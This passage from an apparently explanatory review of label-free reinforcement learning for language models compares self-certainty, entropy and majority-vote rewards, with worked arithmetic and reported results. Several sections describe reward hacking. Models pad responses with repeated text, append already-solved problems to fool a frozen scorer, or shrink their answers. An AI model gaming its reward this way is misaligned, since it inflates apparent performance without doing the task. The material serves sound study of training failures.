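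The programming results for the 3B model look more surprising. Training on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward raised its LiveCodeBench score by two thirds, while training with correct answers did not improve it. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to self-certainty rewarding the whole response, which encourages more explicit reasoning. Their examples also suggest a simpler explanation, that the model may have mainly learned to attempt the task. On one problem, the model returned only the template's placeholder comment, "YOUR CODE HERE", both before training and after 20 training steps. The model trained with correct answers did the same on another problem. Training with self-certainty on programming problems gave the same LiveCodeBench score as training on mathematics, 15.3%, which is consistent with this explanation. The 7B model scored almost the same on LiveCodeBench with either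 reward.

This gain also depends on the KL penalty. With β = 0.005 the 3B model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, but without the penalty it scored 8.1%, below its starting point. Its mathematics scores hardly changed.

Adding the advantages computed from self-certainty and from correct answers, weighting them equally, did no better than using correct answers alone. Training for one pass with self-certainty and then one with correct answers worked better, reaching 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers.

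### Scoring with the current model or a frozen copy

Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current model, so the scorer changes after every update. The alternative is to score every response with a copy of the original model, which seems safer because training doesn't change the copy.

Zhao and colleagues tried scoring responses with the current model and with a frozen copy, and found the frozen copy easier to exploit. Around the hundredth update, the model learned to append an already-solved problem after finishing the given one. The frozen copy predicted this extra text with high certainty, which raised the average score for the whole response. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the current model did the scoring.

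One argument against a fixed scorer is that once the model finds a kind of text that scores well, that kind of text keeps scoring well. A scorer that changes along with the model removes this weakness but introduces another, because the model can now raise its score by becoming more certain about whatever it writes.

Updating the scorer does not guarantee stable training. In the paper's larger runs, Qwen2.5-7B with the original settings solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It did this more as training progressed, even though the current model was the scorer. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per problem stabilised the run. The 3B model's prompt included an explicit instruction to stop after the boxed answer.

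How the score enters the update also matters. In Intuitor, the score only determines which sampled responses become more likely. Zhao and colleagues also tried differentiating self-certainty directly, which adjusts the weights to make every next-token distribution sharper. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Agarwal and colleagues had more success directly minimising entropy, which beat labelled training on LeetCode and one mathematics benchmark.

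### How each reward goes wrong

He and colleagues, some of whom also developed TTRL, compared five intrinsic rewards on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems, tuned the settings separately for each reward, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. They also tracked response length, which helped show how each reward failed.

With raw probability, the responses became very short. The model grew more certain and wrote too little to solve the problems.

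Both entropy-based rewards, average token entropy (as in RENT) and average log-probability, led to repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so adding it improves the average. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model appends 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to 0.13 and the reward rises from −0.50 to −0.13, even though the solution is the same.

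EM-RL's own formulas do not reward this padding, because they use sums. In the same example, the total entropy rises from 50 to 53, so the padded response earns slightly less. But sums favor shorter responses. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the summed log-probability, one of EM-RL's two rewards, response length and accuracy both dropped sharply. Agarwal and colleagues got good results from this family of rewards, but they used a larger model and early stopping, and either difference could explain the better results.

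He et al. suggest that normalising for length, for instance by averaging the log-probability, would probably reduce the bias towards short responses. This may not be enough, because the average log-probability was one of the two rewards that ended in repetition in their own comparison. When Zhao et al. tried the same normalisation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model exploited it by producing overly long responses.

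Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly in the five-way comparison, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Voting ignores the wording of a response, so responses earn no extra reward merely for being short or repetitive. For self-certainty, He and colleagues attribute the slower decline to its comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider less aggressive than maximising probability directly. The coin-toss example is consistent with this, because a model can score well on self-certainty while two continuations remain equally likely. No separate experiment tests either explanation. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, which is why the appended problems fooled the frozen copy.

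Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with entropy minimisation. Qwen2.5-1.5B already produced a lot of repetitive text, and within a few updates on the entropy reward it wrote the same character whatever the prompt. With Qwen2.5-3B, the two rewards reached similar peak accuracy, but over two passes through the data the model trained on entropy steadily lost accuracy and wrote longer responses, while the accuracy of the one trained with Intuitor held steady.

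This seems to conflict with RENT's small lead over Intuitor. The starting models may explain the difference, since RENT's were all instruction-tuned, while Zhao and colleagues used base models that were closer to repetition from the start. Each team also found its own reward to be the best. Intuitor is itself sensitive to the learning rate. At three times the rate that worked, Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse.

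### Certainty about the next word and about the answer

Apart from majority voting, all these rewards measure how predictable each token is, given the question and the text so far, rather than how likely the model is to reach a particular answer. A fluent wrong solution can therefore have predictable tokens even if the model rarely reaches its answer.

Suppose one of the engineer's problems says "at least 5" and the second line of a rollout uses "more than 5" instead. The rest is correct, routine algebra on the wrong inequality. Of the rollout's 200 tokens, 5 have an entropy of 1.0 and the others 0.1, for an average of 0.12. Another 200-token rollout uses the correct inequality, tries a case, reaches a contradiction and starts again. Because several continuations are plausible wherever it changes direction, 25 of its tokens have an entropy of 1.0. The others have 0.1, so its average is 0.21.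 RENT therefore gives the wrong solution the higher reward. If these were the only two rollouts, GRPO would give the wrong one an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1.

The model's certainty about its final answer doesn't help much either. By the time a rollout states its answer, the line above usually contains the number, and the model only has to copy it. In the earlier example, only one of the eight rollouts ended in 30, but the model may well have given "30" a probability of 0.99 in that rollout's last line. Its probability of answering 30 to the question, across all the reasoning it might produce, is closer to one in eight. Estimating this second probability takes several rollouts, which a vote provides.

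This probably explains why Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the final-answer tokens alone were a poor guide. It would also affect RLSF, another method He and colleagues list. RLSF scores only the answer's tokens, using the gap between the most likely token and the second most likely (0.6 in the four-token example).

Certainty carries some information about correctness. On MATH-500, Zhao and colleagues found higher self-certainty for correct responses than for incorrect ones, and the separation was clearest in models trained with Intuitor. But that test pools responses to different questions, and easy questions tend to get responses that are both confident and correct. For the update to help, the more certain of two responses to the same problem has to be the better one more often than not, and, as with agreement, a correlation across questions doesn't establish that.

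## When the most common answer is wrong

Zuo and colleagues point out that most rewards can be correct when the label is wrong, and they use this to explain why TTRL raised scores even on an exam where the vote was usually wrong. Their arithmetic is right but less reassuring than it seems, because training reinforces only the responses that earn a reward.

### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

Label accuracy is the share of questions with a correct label, while reward accuracy is the share of rollouts with a correct reward. Suppose the correct answer to one of the engineer's problems is 7, and her eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9 and 3. The label is 12, the most common answer. The four 12s get a reward of 1 when they should get 0, and the two 7s get 0 when they should get 1. Only the 9 and the 3 get the correct reward, which is 0, so reward accuracy on this problem is 2 out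 of 8.

If the rollouts instead end in 12, 12, 7, 9, 3, 5, 8 and 1, the label is still 12 and still wrong. But only the two 12s and the 7 get the wrong reward, so reward accuracy is 5 out of 8.

A correct label makes every reward on the question correct. With a wrong label, the errors are the rollouts that match the label and the rollouts that are actually correct, so

reward accuracy on the question = 1 − s − c

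where s is the share of rollouts that match the label and c is the share that are correct. Scattered answers keep both shares small.

Zuo and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. At the start, the majority vote gave the correct label for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The most common answer made up just 16.6% of the model's predictions, so even a wrong label matched few rollouts. These figures fit the formula if s + c averages about 13% on the 63% of questions with wrong labels, which produces wrong rewards for 8% of all rollouts.

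They call the effect a "Lucky Hit", because a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 if it differs from the label, even when the label is also wrong. They also conclude, counterintuitively, that a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes and they are more scattered. Label accuracy rarely exceeded 50% during this run, but reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

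### Which errors training reinforces

A program that gave every response a reward of 0 would also have high reward accuracy on a hard exam. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with 12.9% of its AIME responses correct, so this program would be right about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. (The comparison with 92% is approximate, because Zuo and colleagues measured the 12.9% at a lower sampling temperature than they used for training.)

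When the label is wrong, every rewarded response is wrong. Other wrong answers correctly get a reward of zero, but this doesn't help the right answer, which also gets zero. In the engineer's first example, GRPO gives each of the four 12s an advantage of +1, for a total of 4. In the second, it gives each of the two 12s +1.73, for a total of about 3.5. The total push towards 12 is therefore only slightly weaker in the second example, even though reward accuracy is two and a half times as high.

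On AIME, if the most common answer made up 16.6% of the responses, about that share earned a reward. Since 8% of all responses received the wrong reward, up to nearly half of the rewarded responses could have been wrong.

The protection that scattered answers provide also fades as training makes the model more consistent. When every rollout gives the same answer, the rewards on a question are either all correct or all wrong, so reward accuracy equals label accuracy.

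The AIME gain may still be real. The first votes were right on about 11 of the 30 questions, and the trained model's accuracy of 40.2% corresponds to about 12. These totals are consistent with most of the gain coming from the correct labels, but they can't confirm it because they don't show whether the trained model got the same questions right.

In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the rewards in their own TTRL runs against the correct answers. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 370 of the MATH-500 questions, reward accuracy did not improve with training, averaging 94.7% over the first 15 updates and 94.2% over the last 15. In those last updates, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong responses, and the rest were correct responses that received no reward.

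The audit also gives counts for complete runs. The last two columns of this table follow from those counts.

| Model and questions | Reward accuracy | Rewarded responses that were wrong | Correct responses that earned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 94.1% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.7% | 28.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 61.5% | 48.1% | 1.4% |

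The wrong rewards seem to have done little harm in the Qwen run, where the model reached 69.6%, compared with 70.9% when it was trained the same way with correct answers. In the Llama run on AMC, almost half of the rewarded responses were wrong, and the model reached 49.5% when trained on the vote, compared with 88.2% when trained on correct answers. After training on the vote, its pass@32 was 50.0%, almost the same as its pass@1 of 49.5%. It answered half of the 40 questions correctly nearly every time and got the other half wrong in all 32 attempts.

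In one question that Shen and colleagues followed, the task is to find the smallest integer x for which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is real. The answer is 1, since x cannot be less than 1 or equal to 2, but a common mistake gives 3. After TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 3 in all 32 test responses. In a parallel run, a checker trained on other questions with known answers corrected the rewards, and 24 of the 32 responses were right. Shen and colleagues chose this example because the two runs differed so much, so it isn't typical, but it shows that the model could have learned the correct answer.

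Even at the end of training, correct answers often lost the vote. Among 32 samples per question from the TTRL-trained Qwen model, at least one was correct on 344 of the 370 questions, but the majority answer was correct on only 308, so a correct answer was outvoted on 36 questions.

### Two reasons for a wrong label

Wang and colleagues, whose rerun of TTRL found more failures on multiple-choice questions, divide the vote's errors into two kinds. The first, which they call population-majority bias, occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. The second is sampling error, where the most probable answer is right but a finite sample of rollouts happens to contain more of another answer.

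Their derivation assumes that a question has only two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single rollout is correct and m the number of rollouts that vote. The more probable answer is correct if ρ is above ½ and wrong if it is below. Define

- B = 1 if the more probable answer is wrong, and 0 if it is correct
- V = the probability that the vote picks the less probable answer
- U = the probability that the label is wrong.

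If the more probable answer is correct, the label is wrong only when the vote misses that answer, so U = V. If the more probable answer is wrong, the vote has to miss it for the label to be right, so U = 1 − V. One formula covers both cases:

U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

The bound on V comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. It implies that the average of m independent yes-or-no draws falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²), and the same limit applies to overshooting. The vote picks the less probable answer only if the share of correct rollouts crosses from ρ to the other side of ½, a distance of |ρ − ½|. Therefore

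V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With m = 32 rollouts and ρ = 0.7, the exponent is −2 × 32 × 0.04 = −2.56, so V is at most 0.077 and the label is wrong at most 7.7% of the time. (The bound is loose. The exact probability is about 1%.) With ρ = 0.3, the distance from ½ is the same, so the bound on V is too, but the label is now wrong at least 92.3% of the time. Doubling the rollouts to 64 makes the label more reliable when ρ = 0.7, lowering the maximum error rate to 0.6%, but less reliable when ρ = 0.3, raising the minimum error rate to 99.4%.

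Close votes need far more samples. At ρ = 0.55, about 600 rollouts are needed before the bound falls to 5%.

The engineer's most common answer was right on 26 problems and wrong on 14. Suppose each of these 40 problems had two possible answers, the most common answer was also the more probable one, and ρ was always at least 0.2 away from ½. With 32 rollouts, the expected share of wrong labels would be within 7.7 percentage points of 14/40, or 35%. More rollouts would move it toward 35%, not toward zero. Wang and colleagues include this share in a bound on the error of a model trained on such labels, and neither more rollouts nor more training pairs can remove it from the bound.

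In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 to 64 made the labels less variable and the training curves steadier, as the theory predicts for sampling error.

The votes show how large the sampling error is likely to be, since a 17-to-15 result could easily have gone the other way, but they don't show the bias. A question with ρ = 0.7 and one with ρ = 0.3 both typically produce votes of about 22 to 10, and the counts don't show which majority is correct. Large majorities may be right more often than small ones across a whole exam, but identifying the exceptions generally requires information from outside the votes, such as a program that checks the calculations.

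Bias drove accuracy to zero in one run by Wang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where 0.8% of its responses were correct at the start. Almost none of the labels were correct at any point in training, yet the share of rollouts giving the most common answer rose to nearly 100%.

### What the two-answer assumption leaves out

With more than two possible answers, ½ is no longer the threshold, because the result also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Sampling error then depends on the gap between the leading answers. If the most probable answer has probability p₁ and a rival has p₂, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the rival gets at least as many votes with probability at most exp(−m(p₁ − p₂)²/2). With two answers, this is the same as the earlier bound.

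On hard questions the gap can be small. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 17%, close to the average on AIME, and a rival has 12%. With 64 rollouts the bound is 92%, which is too loose to be useful. The actual chance that this rival beats the leading answer is a little under one in four, and there may be several rivals. Labels on such questions can be wrong for both reasons at once.

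Assuming only two possible answers also rules out the Lucky Hit, in which a wrong response correctly gets zero reward because it differs from the wrong label. With two answers, any rollout that differs from a wrong label must be correct, so a wrong label makes every reward on the question wrong. The analysis therefore overstates the share of wrong rewards on open-ended questions, where many answers are possible. It doesn't overstate the share of rewarded responses that are wrong, which is 100% after a wrong vote with any number of answers.

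Finally, the analysis holds the model fixed and applies to each update separately. In a real run, training on a wrong label changes the model that produces the next vote, so the share of biased questions can grow or shrink.

### PC-Dr.DPO and smaller updates for close votes

Bias generally can't be detected from the votes, so Wang and colleagues try to limit the damage from sampling error. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Here, only the preferred response ends in the label. The method reweights these pairs separately for each question, hence its full name, Prompt-Conditional Distributionally Robust DPO.

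For each pair, the method computes a number ν between 0 and 1. It equals ½ if the model's relative preference for the two responses hasn't changed since the previous round, and rises as training moves the model towards the preferred response. In ordinary DPO, a pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − ν, so pairs that the model has already adjusted to contribute less. PC-Dr.DPO also gives each pair a weight proportional to

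ν^(1/β), with β = 2κ

where κ is the share of rollouts behind the most common answer. A weak majority gives a small β, which concentrates the weight on pairs with a high ν. Those pairs contribute little to the gradient, so the update tends to be smaller.

For two pairs with ν = 0.6 and ν = 0.4, the weighted average of 1 − ν is 0.49 if nearly all the rollouts gave the same answer, which puts κ close to 1, and 0.46 if the leading answer had only a quarter of the votes. This difference is modest. At the start of each round every ν is exactly ½, so all the weights are equal and the size of the majority has no effect until the first gradient steps have changed the model.

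The method also chooses the label with a score instead of a plain count. For each answer, the score adds up how much the latest update raised the log-probability of each rollout that gave that answer. The first time all the rollouts on a question agree, the method caches them. If a later vote favours a different answer, it discards the new pairs and trains the model to reproduce the cached responses. This protects a correct answer from a later bad vote, but it can also stop a later vote from correcting a wrong answer.

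Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Their results table shows that these 24 were 18 clear wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. In the other six combinations, at least one of the three methods did better.

The largest gains came on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where TTRL had done the most harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 39.5%, and scored 10.9% with TTRL and 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 53.6%, and scored 46.0% with TTRL and 64.7% with PC-Dr.DPO. On MATH-500, PC-Dr.DPO beat the next-best method by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

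It is harder to tell which part of the method caused the improvement. The comparison with TTRL changes both the training algorithm and the weighting, because TTRL uses GRPO here. When Wang and colleagues fixed β at 2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy was 42.0% on AMC and 72.3% on MATH-500, compared with 45.8% and 73.3% for the full method. But the full method's β is never above 2 and usually lower, so this test changes the average strength of the reweighting as well as its dependence on the vote. Replacing the score with a plain count gave 44.6% on AMC and 71.4% on MATH-500. Removing the cache lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

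### How a correct answer disappears

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* follows individual questions through training. The researchers, at the Chinese company Meituan, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. As in the original TTRL experiments, the vote used 64 rollouts and the update used 32.

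They describe three phases on questions that end up wrong. At first, the label switches between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Each time the wrong answer wins the vote, the update makes it more probable and the correct answer less probable. Eventually the wrong answer wins every vote, and the correct answer almost vanishes from the samples. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the Correct-Answer Extinction Window.

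A fairly small shift in the model can take majority voting from occasionally producing the correct label to almost never producing it. Suppose only two answers are in contention. If 45% of a model's responses are correct, the correct answer wins about one vote in five among 64 rollouts. If its share drops to 35%, it wins fewer than one in a hundred. Once the correct answer stops appearing among the rollouts, even a correct label could not reinforce it.

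For Llama on MATH-500, the study tracked the questions that the model stopped answering correctly during training or never solved. Early on, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes on these questions. By the last third of training, it received almost none. The paper says that once answers to a question had deteriorated, they rarely became reliably correct again, but it gives no count of the exceptions. It also calls the damage irreversible, which is a stronger claim than "rarely".

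Shen and colleagues' results support the idea that a model can lose the ability to find some correct answers during training. Qwen3-1.7B found a correct answer within 32 samples on 36 of the 40 AMC questions before training, 31 after TTRL, and 37 after training with the correct answers. TTRL still raised pass@1 from 46.1% to 56.1%, so an engineer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed the loss.

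The extinction-window study measures how common such losses are by comparing each question's accuracy over the first three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with its accuracy over the last five. "Degraded" questions start at 50% or higher and fall by more than 20 points. "Learned" questions start below 15% and finish at 50% or higher. "Stable" questions start at 70% or higher and finish at 60% or higher. The table shows the share of MATH-500 questions in each group after TTRL, and pass@1 before and after training.

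| Model | Stable | Degraded | Learned | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8% | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9 → 89.1 |

The authors conclude that TTRL mostly makes the model more consistent on questions it could already solve, in line with He and colleagues' account of sharpening. They also conclude that it makes the model worse on far more questions than it teaches the model to solve, by 31 to 1 in their overall breakdown.

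That ratio depends partly on the definitions. A question that falls from 75% to 54% counts as degraded, but one that rises from 20% to 90% doesn't count as learned because it started above 15%. Starting accuracy is an average over three checkpoints, so a question that the model learns very early may seem solved from the start. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points on MATH-500 although only 0.4% of the questions counted as learned, so the label misses most of the improvement.

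The Llama results have a more serious problem. The study reports that accuracy on degraded questions fell by an average of 63 points, so their final accuracy averaged at most 37%. Even with the most generous assumptions about the other groups, the model's final accuracy on MATH-500 would be below 45%, but the study reports 52.1%. Differences in how it measured the two quantities might explain part of the gap, but the claim that more than half of the questions deteriorated needs independent confirmation.

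This run was also unusually weak. Zuo and colleagues reached 61.6% with the same model and questions, and Wang and colleagues' rerun of TTRL reached 57.4%. The extinction-window study trained for 30 passes through MATH-500, compared with 10 episodes in the original work, and didn't use a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Together, these differences could have caused some of the losses. When Wang and colleagues trained this model with PC-Dr.DPO, it still solved about 90% of the MATH-500 questions that its initial vote had got right.

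The three-phase account doesn't fully explain the degraded group either. These questions start with an accuracy of at least 50%, so the correct answer should usually win the vote and become more common. Something else must first make it less common than a wrong answer. The authors suggest that training on hard questions worsens performance on easier ones. This is plausible because the model uses the same weights for all questions, but they don't test it separately.

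### Acting before the label settles

The study's remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate as a warning sign. A question's flip rate is the share of the last five steps in which its majority answer changed. In the study's runs, the flip rate usually rose early in training and then dropped before accuracy did.

TTRL-Guard changes the training in three ways.

- It reduces the weight of a question's update while the flip rate is high. The weight has to act on the question's whole contribution to the update, since GRPO's normalisation would cancel a factor that scaled all its rewards equally.
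- While the label is unstable, it gives a small reward to any minority answer that has at least a quarter of the responses.
- If a question's label was once unstable and its leading answer has since averaged more than half of the responses, it skips the update with a probability of 70%.

TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy over the four benchmarks from TTRL's 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. On Llama, a competing method, SCOPE, did slightly better, at 29.6%. The largest relative gain, 54%, was for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, or between two and three more problems out of 30.

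TTRL-Guard reduced the share of MATH-500 questions on which Llama had large or moderate accuracy losses from 60.2% to 28.0%. The share classed as learned rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. By the study's own categories, TTRL-Guard mainly preserves correct answers the model already had.

According to the paper, the method should work best when a model starts with about 30% to 70% accuracy. Below that range there may be no correct minority answer to protect, and above it few questions are at risk. The paper also warns that settings that suit one set of questions may hurt on another.

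A falling flip rate means that a label has settled, whether or not it is correct. A question that settles on the correct answer after some competition meets the same conditions for skipping as one that settles on a wrong one. The reward for minority answers has a similar weakness, because any wrong answer with a quarter of the responses qualifies. Accuracy fell when minority answers had more than the default weight.

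## How far the gains come from what the model already knew

Once a question's label has settled, every further update makes the same answer more probable. He and colleagues conclude from a proof that intrinsic rewards amplify the model's existing preferences without adding knowledge, though TTRL's results show that one of the proof's assumptions fails in practice. Other researchers have raised the scores of Qwen models with random rewards, so some of the gain may have little to do with the votes.

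### The sharpening theorem

The proof starts from the usual objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise J. This requires r(y) − β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] to have the same value for every response, and solving for π gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

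where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With the majority reward, r is 1 for responses that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If p is the majority answer's share of the model's responses before the update and p* its share afterwards, then

p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

A full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose 40% of the engineer's rollouts on a problem end in 12, more than in any other number. The odds of 12 are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. With β = 1, one full update multiplies them by 2.72, which raises the share to 0.64. If each later penalty is measured from the most recently updated model, a second update raises the share to 0.83 and a third to 0.93.

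He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. The second assumption allows for real gradient steps, which go only part of the way. If each update went all the way, the combined share of the other answers would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) per update, or about 0.37 with β = 1. In the limit, the model gives the initial majority answer every time. Its different ways of reaching that answer keep their original relative probabilities, so a sound derivation does not become more likely relative to a lucky guess that reaches the same answer.

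The theorem also implies a final score for a whole exam. The starting model's most common answer was right on 26 of the engineer's 40 problems. If the theorem held for all 40, single samples would end up 65% accurate, the same as the starting model's majority vote with unlimited samples. This would be an improvement if single samples started below 65%, and it would require no new knowledge.

He and colleagues extend the argument to other intrinsic rewards in what they call a proof sketch. The sketch works well for EMPO, which rewards each response with its answer's share of the sampled responses. With β = 1, if one answer has 62.5% of the responses and another has 25%, a full update raises the ratio between them from 2.5 to about 3.6. The sketch has a gap for average log-probability because it assumes that a more probable response always earns a higher reward, which can fail when responses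 differ in length. A ten-token response at 0.9 per token is much more probable than a hundred-token response at 0.95 per token (0.35 compared with 0.006), but its average log-probability is lower. He and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

### Testing the assumptions

To check that the majority answer doesn't change during training, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer stayed the same on all four problems, while its share of the vote rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

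This test leaves out two ways the majority answer can change in an ordinary run. With 8 or 64 rollouts instead of 1,024, a different answer can be the most common by chance. Training on one problem also changes the weights the model uses for the others. The extinction-window study, which trained on whole exams, found that labels switched back and forth early in training.

The proof also measures the KL penalty from the current model at every step, so the anchor moves along with the policy. GRPO normally measures it from a fixed reference model. With a fixed anchor and a fixed majority answer, the optimum is the same at every step:

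p_limit = p₀ · e^(1/β) / (p₀ · e^(1/β) + 1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the answer's share in the reference model. In the example with β = 1, the share would rise from 0.40 to 0.64 and stay there. A fixed anchor therefore keeps the model from becoming fully certain, at least in theory.

In practice β is usually too small for this to help. Raising the share from 0.40 to 1 produces a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the penalty is only 0.037, while the average reward rises by 0.6. The limit is then about two parts in a hundred billion below 1.

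He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default runs. Adding one with β = 0.005 delayed the eventual decline by only about 40 steps. They attribute this to the reward and the penalty pulling in opposite directions and making training oscillate. A simpler explanation may be that a penalty of less than 0.005 is too small to offset a gain of 0.6.

### Accuracy above the first majority vote

If training only taught the model to give its initial majority answer every time, its accuracy could not exceed that of the starting model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC and report that its average accuracy over 16 samples ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy (maj@16). Majority-vote accuracy also rose during training, so the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions.

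The size of the trained models' margin over voting is uncertain. He et al. compared single samples from TTRL-trained models with votes of up to 1,024 samples from the starting models. For the 1.5B model, the largest vote was 37.3% accurate and single samples after training were 48.9% accurate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%. He et al. label the exam AIME 2024, but both trained scores are identical to those Zuo et al. report for AMC, so the label is probably a mistake. If so, the smaller model's margin is closer to 12 points than to 20.

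More samples in the initial vote would not have closed this gap. The 1.5B model's vote was 38.1% accurate with 16 samples and slightly less accurate with 1,024.

He and colleagues interpret the comparison as evidence that TTRL lets the model solve a broader range of problems. The comparison doesn't establish this, and the interpretation is hard to reconcile with their view that intrinsic rewards only amplify existing preferences. A majority vote discards a correct answer in second place, even if the model gives it 30% of the time. Training that moves this answer into first place raises accuracy above that of the initial vote without teaching the model to solve any new problems. Pass@k is a better test of the range of problems a model can solve, and in Shen and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-1.7B on AMC, pass@32 fell during TTRL while pass@1 rose.

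### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues also investigated how a wrong answer can become right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems. Each run made 100 passes over its one problem with eight rollouts at a time, and used the average log-probability as the reward instead of a vote.

The model's greedy answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 of the 25 runs, twice to right and once to wrong. In the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. With so few problems, the true rate of such changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

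On the two problems that became right, greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, gave a wrong answer at first, but the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. The model's confidence in complete responses therefore already favoured the right answer. On the problem that became wrong, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong.

A second experiment tested whether training on one problem affects others. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and again trained the model on each alone. They then tested it on the two problems whose answers had become right in the first experiment. The model's answers to both changed from wrong to right, although training had included neither problem and had mostly reinforced wrong responses to a different one.

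TTRL may beat the initial vote because what the model learns on some problems helps it on others. Training on the engineer's 26 correctly labelled problems may teach the model general habits, such as finishing its calculations or stating one clear answer. These habits may make correct responses more common on some of the other 14. If the correct answer overtakes the wrong one on any of these, the next vote labels that problem correctly, and training then reinforces the correct answer directly.

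The experiment shows only that such transfer can happen. The two test problems were among the easiest to correct, because the model had already learned to answer them correctly when trained on them alone. A more informative measure would be how often training on wrong answers corrects the model's answer to a randomly chosen problem.

In another run, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems they had chosen because its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. The majority answer was right for one or two problems in the first steps, but for none after step 100. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. With these majority answers as labels, the model could have learned almost nothing about which answers were correct, so the improvement must have come from something else that training changed.

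Transfer can also reduce accuracy. In one deliberately extreme run, He and colleagues took a single vote on each of 1,024 problems and used the results as fixed labels for 1,024 updates. The model learned to match every label, but its accuracy on three other sets of competition problems fell to zero. The theorem predicts the perfect agreement but not the fall in accuracy on other problems, because it describes each problem separately.

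### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a reward needs to track correctness in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems separate from MATH-500, changing only the reward between runs. The table gives the improvement on MATH-500 after 300 steps, from a starting accuracy of 49.4%.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
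|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

The majority vote led the incorrect labels by only 3 points and the coin toss by less than 6. Most of its 27-point gain on this model and benchmark was therefore available without any information about which answers were right. (Unlike TTRL, this version of the vote fixed its labels before training and didn't use the test questions.)

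On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, while rewards based on correct answers added 15.3. The AIME 2025 questions were written too late to appear in any of the models' training data. On those questions, rewards based on correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

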